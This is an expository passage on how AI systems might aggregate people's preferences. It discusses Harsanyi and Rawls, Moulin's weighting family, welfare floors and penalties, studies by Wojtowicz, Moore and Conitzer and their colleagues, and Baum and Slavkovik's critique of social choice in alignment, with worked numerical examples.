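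We can apply a similar rule to the book by leaving out everyone's preferences about what the other person reads. The totals are then 10 if nobody reads it, 6 if Ann does and 16 if Ben does, so the machine lets Ben read it, as the two rights also required. But when all their preferences are counted, Ann and Ben would both rather Ann read it. The Pareto premise of Harsanyi's theorem therefore has to apply only to the preferences that remain, and the theorem doesn't determine which ones to remove.

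Harsanyi also wanted to exclude choices that people make rashly or when strongly excited. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that this makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The threat to freedom seems especially serious when a machine decides which choices to exclude. If it can classify any choice it disagrees with as rash, it can override people while claiming to give them what they really want. The exclusion is safer if the person can contest it. For example, the machine could ask Ben to confirm a risky choice the next day, and count it if he does.

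### Extra weight for the worst off

Rawls's rule gives all the weight to whoever is worst off. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, argued that it would lead to absurd decisions. Suppose a thousand people have a utility of 5 each, and the machine could raise 999 of them to 10 by lowering the other, Cat, to 4.99. Rawls's rule forbids this, so 999 people each miss a gain of 5 to spare Cat a loss of 0.01.

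A designer can choose something between the two rules. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe a family of rules from the economist Hervé Moulin that contains the sum, the Nash product and the worst-off rule. In its usual form, the machine replaces each utility u with

u^(1 – a) / (1 – a)

before adding. The number a sets how much the rule favours the worse off. If a is 0, the result is the ordinary sum. At a = 1 the formula breaks down and the logarithm of u takes its place, which gives the Nash product with a baseline of 0. As a grows without limit, the ranking approaches the worst-off rule. With Ann's and Ben's numbers and no lotteries, the machine picks P until a reaches about 0.82, and S after that.

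The result also depends on where we set zero. If we add 100 to every number in the table, the products become 11,110 for P and 10,812 for S, so even a = 1 now favours P. Designers who use this family must therefore decide what a utility of zero means for each person, which the sum rule didn't require.

Utilitarians reply that the sum already helps badly off people, because they usually gain more from the same resources. A hundred dollars makes more difference to someone who can't afford food than to a millionaire, so giving extra weight to the poorer person's gain would count the same need twice. This is a good reply when the worst-off people are easy to help. It doesn't cover someone with a severe illness who gains little from any treatment, and the recommendations of the weighted and unweighted sums differ most in such cases.

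### A floor for every agent

A floor is a less demanding way to protect people. The machine must give every agent a minimum and may then maximise the total. Suppose Ann and Ben must each have at least 2. P leaves Ben with 1, Q leaves Ann with 0 and R leaves Ben with 0, so S is the only sure option that meets the floor. Its total is 8, which is 3 less than P's total of 11.

The floor lowers the total much less if it applies to expected utility. A lottery with an 8/9 chance of P and a 1/9 chance of Q gives Ann an expected 8.89 and Ben exactly 2, which meets the floor. The expected total is 10.89, only 0.11 below P's. But the lottery is certain to leave one of them below 2, because Ben has 1 if P comes up and Ann has 0 if Q does.

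A floor on expected utility is enough if the machine makes hundreds of small decisions for the same two people, because the average is what matters to them. But if it decides only once, and a person needs a utility of 2 to survive, Ben will probably die with only that floor in place.

A floor also needs a scale. If we double Ben's numbers, P gives him 2 and meets the floor, although nothing about his life has changed. Designers can avoid this by describing the floor instead of giving a number, for example by requiring that nobody does worse than if the machine had done nothing. This rule needs no comparison between people, but it gives little protection to those who already have very little.

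Floors stop a utility monster from taking everything, but as utilitarians will point out, they can also require giving nearly everything to one person. If Cat is so ill that bringing her up to the floor would take most of the hospital's budget, the machine has to spend it on her, even if the money would save hundreds of others. And if no amount of money would be enough, no option meets the constraint.

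### Constraints as utilities

An added agent with the right utility function can make the sum match any function of the outcomes, so it can imitate a constraint. For the floor of 2, its utility function can subtract 4 points from any outcome that leaves someone below 2. The scores are then 7 for P, 6 for Q, 6 for R and 8 for S, and the machine picks S.

The penalty behaves differently from the constraint when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a new action has a 90 per cent chance of an outcome that meets the floor and has a total of 20, and a 10 per cent chance of P. It scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 7 = 18.7, so the machine takes it, leaving a 10 per cent chance that Ben ends up below the floor. A larger penalty would prevent this, but with any finite penalty, a large enough gain can outweigh a small enough risk.

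If killing someone carries an infinite penalty, no gain can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. Almost everything a machine does has such a chance, so the machine would choose whichever action made that chance smallest and use the total utility only to break ties. Such a machine also violates Continuity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

Another solution is to allow any action whose risk of causing a death is below a limit, say 0.1 per cent, but the risks add up over many actions. A machine that takes a thousand actions just under that limit has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one death if the risks are independent. The designers could apply the limit to everything the machine will ever do, but they would then have to decide who may use up the total risk allowed.

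Penalizing violations of a right can also lead the machine to violate it. If every killing subtracts the same number of points from the sum, the machine will kill one person to stop someone else from killing two. Nozick called this "utilitarianism of rights" and contrasted it with constraints on what each agent may do. Designers can penalize only killings by the machine itself, but the machine might then kill one person today to avoid killing two tomorrow. To rule that out, they have to forbid killing at each decision separately, whatever it would prevent.

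### Floors and weights in AI training

Floors on expected utility are easier to handle mathematically. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the options' features.

Suppose the system allocates kidneys and has to choose between Dan, who has waited 2 years longer, and Eve, who would gain 3 more years of life. Ann values a year of waiting at 0.5 and a year of life at 1, so she prefers Eve by 2 units. Ben values a year of waiting at 1 and a year of life at 0.5, so he prefers Dan by 0.5. A coin toss would pick Dan 50 per cent of the time. If the system instead picks him 80 per cent of the time, Ben gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and Ann loses 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

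We can get the same result by applying the 0.3 to the features first. The system delivers 0.6 more years of waiting time served and 0.9 fewer years of life than a coin toss would. Wojtowicz and colleagues average these figures over all the decisions the system will face and call the result its impact. Each person's gain or loss follows from the impact and their own values, so for this purpose a model with billions of parameters can be described by one number per feature.

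The impacts a system can achieve form a shape with flat sides and no dents, like the area with corners P, Q, R and S. A floor cuts off part of this shape along a flat surface. Finding the highest total in what remains is a linear optimisation problem, a kind computers solve routinely.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works like extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below it. For Ann and Ben, the floor of 2 raises Ben's weight from 1 to 10/9, the weight at which P and Q tie. The extra 1/9 is also the amount the total falls for each unit added to Ben's minimum. The new weights are not enough by themselves, because P and Q tie and the machine still needs the floor to determine which lottery over them to take. If the machine can't use lotteries, no weights can replace the floor, because none give S the highest weighted sum.

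Designers can choose among several floors. They can require that nobody does worse than under coin tosses, or that nobody loses more than 5 per cent of the best they could have had. They can also set the highest floor that everyone can have at once, which amounts to Rawls's rule. With lotteries, that floor is 5.26 for Ann and Ben, and the total is 10.53.

A related constraint lets people lose something if others gain enough. A number between 0 and 1, called public spirit, sets how much loss people will accept. At 0, they accept no loss, and at 1, they accept any loss if the weighted average rises. Moving from Q to P would lower Ben's utility by 9 units and raise the average of his and Ann's utilities by only 0.5. He would need a public spirit of about 0.95 to accept this, so few people in his position would agree.

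The researchers applied their method to real choices about kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 people, maximising the total left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Floors on individual welfare protected them, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose. Most of this loss came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to satisfy together with everyone else's. A different constraint, which limits how much including one person may reduce the others' welfare, would shift relative weight away from such people. Designers therefore have to choose between protecting people with unusual preferences and protecting everyone else from the resulting loss.

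Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured the cost of a safeguard against lying. For each decision, the system picks a person at random and does what that person would do. Nobody can gain by exaggerating, but the total is lower than it could be:

| Decisions about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
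| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the share of people on the larger side minus the share on the smaller side, so 0.66 means an average split of 83 to 17. The more people agree, the less it matters whom the system picks. These percentages measure the loss from ensuring honesty, and the loss from a floor may be larger or smaller.

The trolley figures are the least reliable, because the fitted utilities predicted only 60 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back, compared with 88 per cent for kidneys. The food data came from just 19 people. Better data would not change the fact that, in the kidney study, the people whose utilities count are survey respondents with opinions about who should get a kidney. A floor guarantees that the system follows each respondent's opinions to some extent, without guaranteeing any patient a kidney. Even if the respondents were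 the patients, the floor would apply to the average over all decisions, so it could not replace a right that holds in every case.

### Do people prefer the sum?

Moore and colleagues tested which rule people find more convincing. Participants imagined a health department choosing among three proposals that would each affect three equally large groups, and had to say which proposal was the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits for an appointment, shorter journeys, lower costs or longer lives. In one scenario, a proposal would save the groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars per visit, and another would save each group 51 dollars. The first has the higher sum (203 to 153), and the second has the higher product (132,651 to 10,201).

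Some participants saw a chart in which the largest area marked the highest sum, some saw a chart in which the largest volume marked the highest product, and others saw both charts or neither. When the two rules disagreed, most people chose the Nash product's proposal:

| Charts | Nash product | Sum | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 | 26 | 25 |
| Volume | 145 | 38 | 33 |
| Both | 158 | 24 | 34 |
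| None | 116 | 37 | 63 |

The charts probably didn't cause the result, since the Nash product did best with the chart that favoured the sum, but they did help people understand the task. When both rules recommended the same proposal, people picked it in 73 per cent of responses with the area chart but only 42 per cent without a chart, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

Participants also preferred the Nash product to the worst-off rule. Moore and colleagues also tested a version of the sum that subtracts points for inequality, and participants preferred the Nash product wherever the two rules gave different answers. For some penalty sizes, however, the two rules gave the same answer in every tested scenario, so participants may just have been adding benefits and subtracting something for inequality.

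A utilitarian could also reply that the numbers in the scenarios were dollars, days, minutes and years, not utilities. If the first 50 dollars matter more to people than the next 50, the equal proposal may have the higher total utility. Suppose utility is the square root of the money saved. The unequal proposal then scores 1 + 10.05 + 10.05 = 21.1 and the equal one 3 × 7.14 = 21.4, so the sum rule picks the equal one, as the Nash product does. Participants who reasoned like this would be utilitarians, although their answers counted as support for the Nash product. The word "compromise" may also have led people to look for a proposal with something for everyone. They might have answered differently if asked which proposal would do the most good.

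All the participants were adults in the United States, and only a fifth of the people who took the qualifying test passed it. Even so, the result suggests that people may not accept a sum of whatever quantities are easiest for designers to measure. How often the choice of rule matters depends on the decisions. The two rules disagreed in 15 per cent of cases in a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas, but in under 1 per cent of cases that Moore and colleagues built from a large survey about self-driving cars.

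### Who sets the limits?

Someone has to decide which rights the machine must respect, which preferences it should ignore and how high to set the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions concentrate power in whoever makes them, but don't settle who that should be. They add that companies already make such decisions when they choose whose comparisons to use for RLHF. Roff similarly treated designing a reward as a moral choice.

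Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want the people affected to have a say. They think social choice theory, the study of how groups make joint decisions, could help developers decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. For example, developers train some language models on a written list of principles called a constitution. Researchers wrote an early one themselves, in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, but a representative assembly could write future ones.

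Conitzer and colleagues expect this to make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect better answers to factual questions, because a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important. They warn that without such methods, AI systems may marginalise large groups of people and create conflict between groups, or between the AI systems that represent them.

A group can vote on a floor or a right, but the result may depend on the voting rule. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options:

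| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same votes can elect any of the three options, depending on the voting method. Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These results form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest one, A's win over B, and B comes first.

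Baum and Slavkovik see this as a general problem. They argue that adding up people's views "merely relocates" the moral choices, often to places where they are harder to see. Someone still has to decide who may vote, how to measure their views and which rule to use. Seth Baum, a different author, made the same argument in 2020 about whose values an AI system should count.

One example is a program that decides whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in the Vietnam War. Removing it has one point in its favour, the protection of children. Keeping it has two, since the photograph is in the public domain and is historically important. If an option needs at least two points in its favour, only keeping the photograph is permissible. If one point against an option is enough to rule it out, neither option is permissible. A vote on which features matter would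 not settle which of these tests to apply.

They also question anonymity, the condition that who holds which view should make no difference. Anonymity seems fair in an election, but a doctor's opinion on who needs treatment first may deserve more weight than a passer-by's, and a phone's owner should perhaps make the final decision about which pictures it shows. Choosing a procedure that treats everyone alike therefore already assumes that such differences don't matter.

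The voting example supports Baum and Slavkovik, and Conitzer and colleagues do not claim that social choice theory is free of moral choices. They write that developers need to decide which people to include, and that small children and animals may need others to represent them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a more recent survey (2026), takes a similar position. It describes alignment as the search for fair principles for including people's different values, and recommends handling disagreement explicitly. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much a collective procedure can achieve, and less about whether moral choices remain.

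Supporters of social choice have to show that people who disagree about the result can agree on a procedure. This is plausible if people choose the procedure before they know which result it favours, but the wider acceptance that Conitzer and colleagues expect is still a prediction. Supporters also have to say what happens when a majority votes to abolish a minority's floor. If the procedure must not allow this, at least one limit has to come from somewhere other than the vote.

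Baum and Slavkovik want machines to base decisions on explicit moral reasons that people can inspect, challenge and revise, but they accept that no moral theory has enough support to supply those reasons. If a hospital publishes its reasons for setting the floor at 2 and half its patients reject them, someone still has to decide whether to change the floor. Baum and Slavkovik would have to show how to settle such a challenge without a vote, or explain why the vote they choose is the right one.
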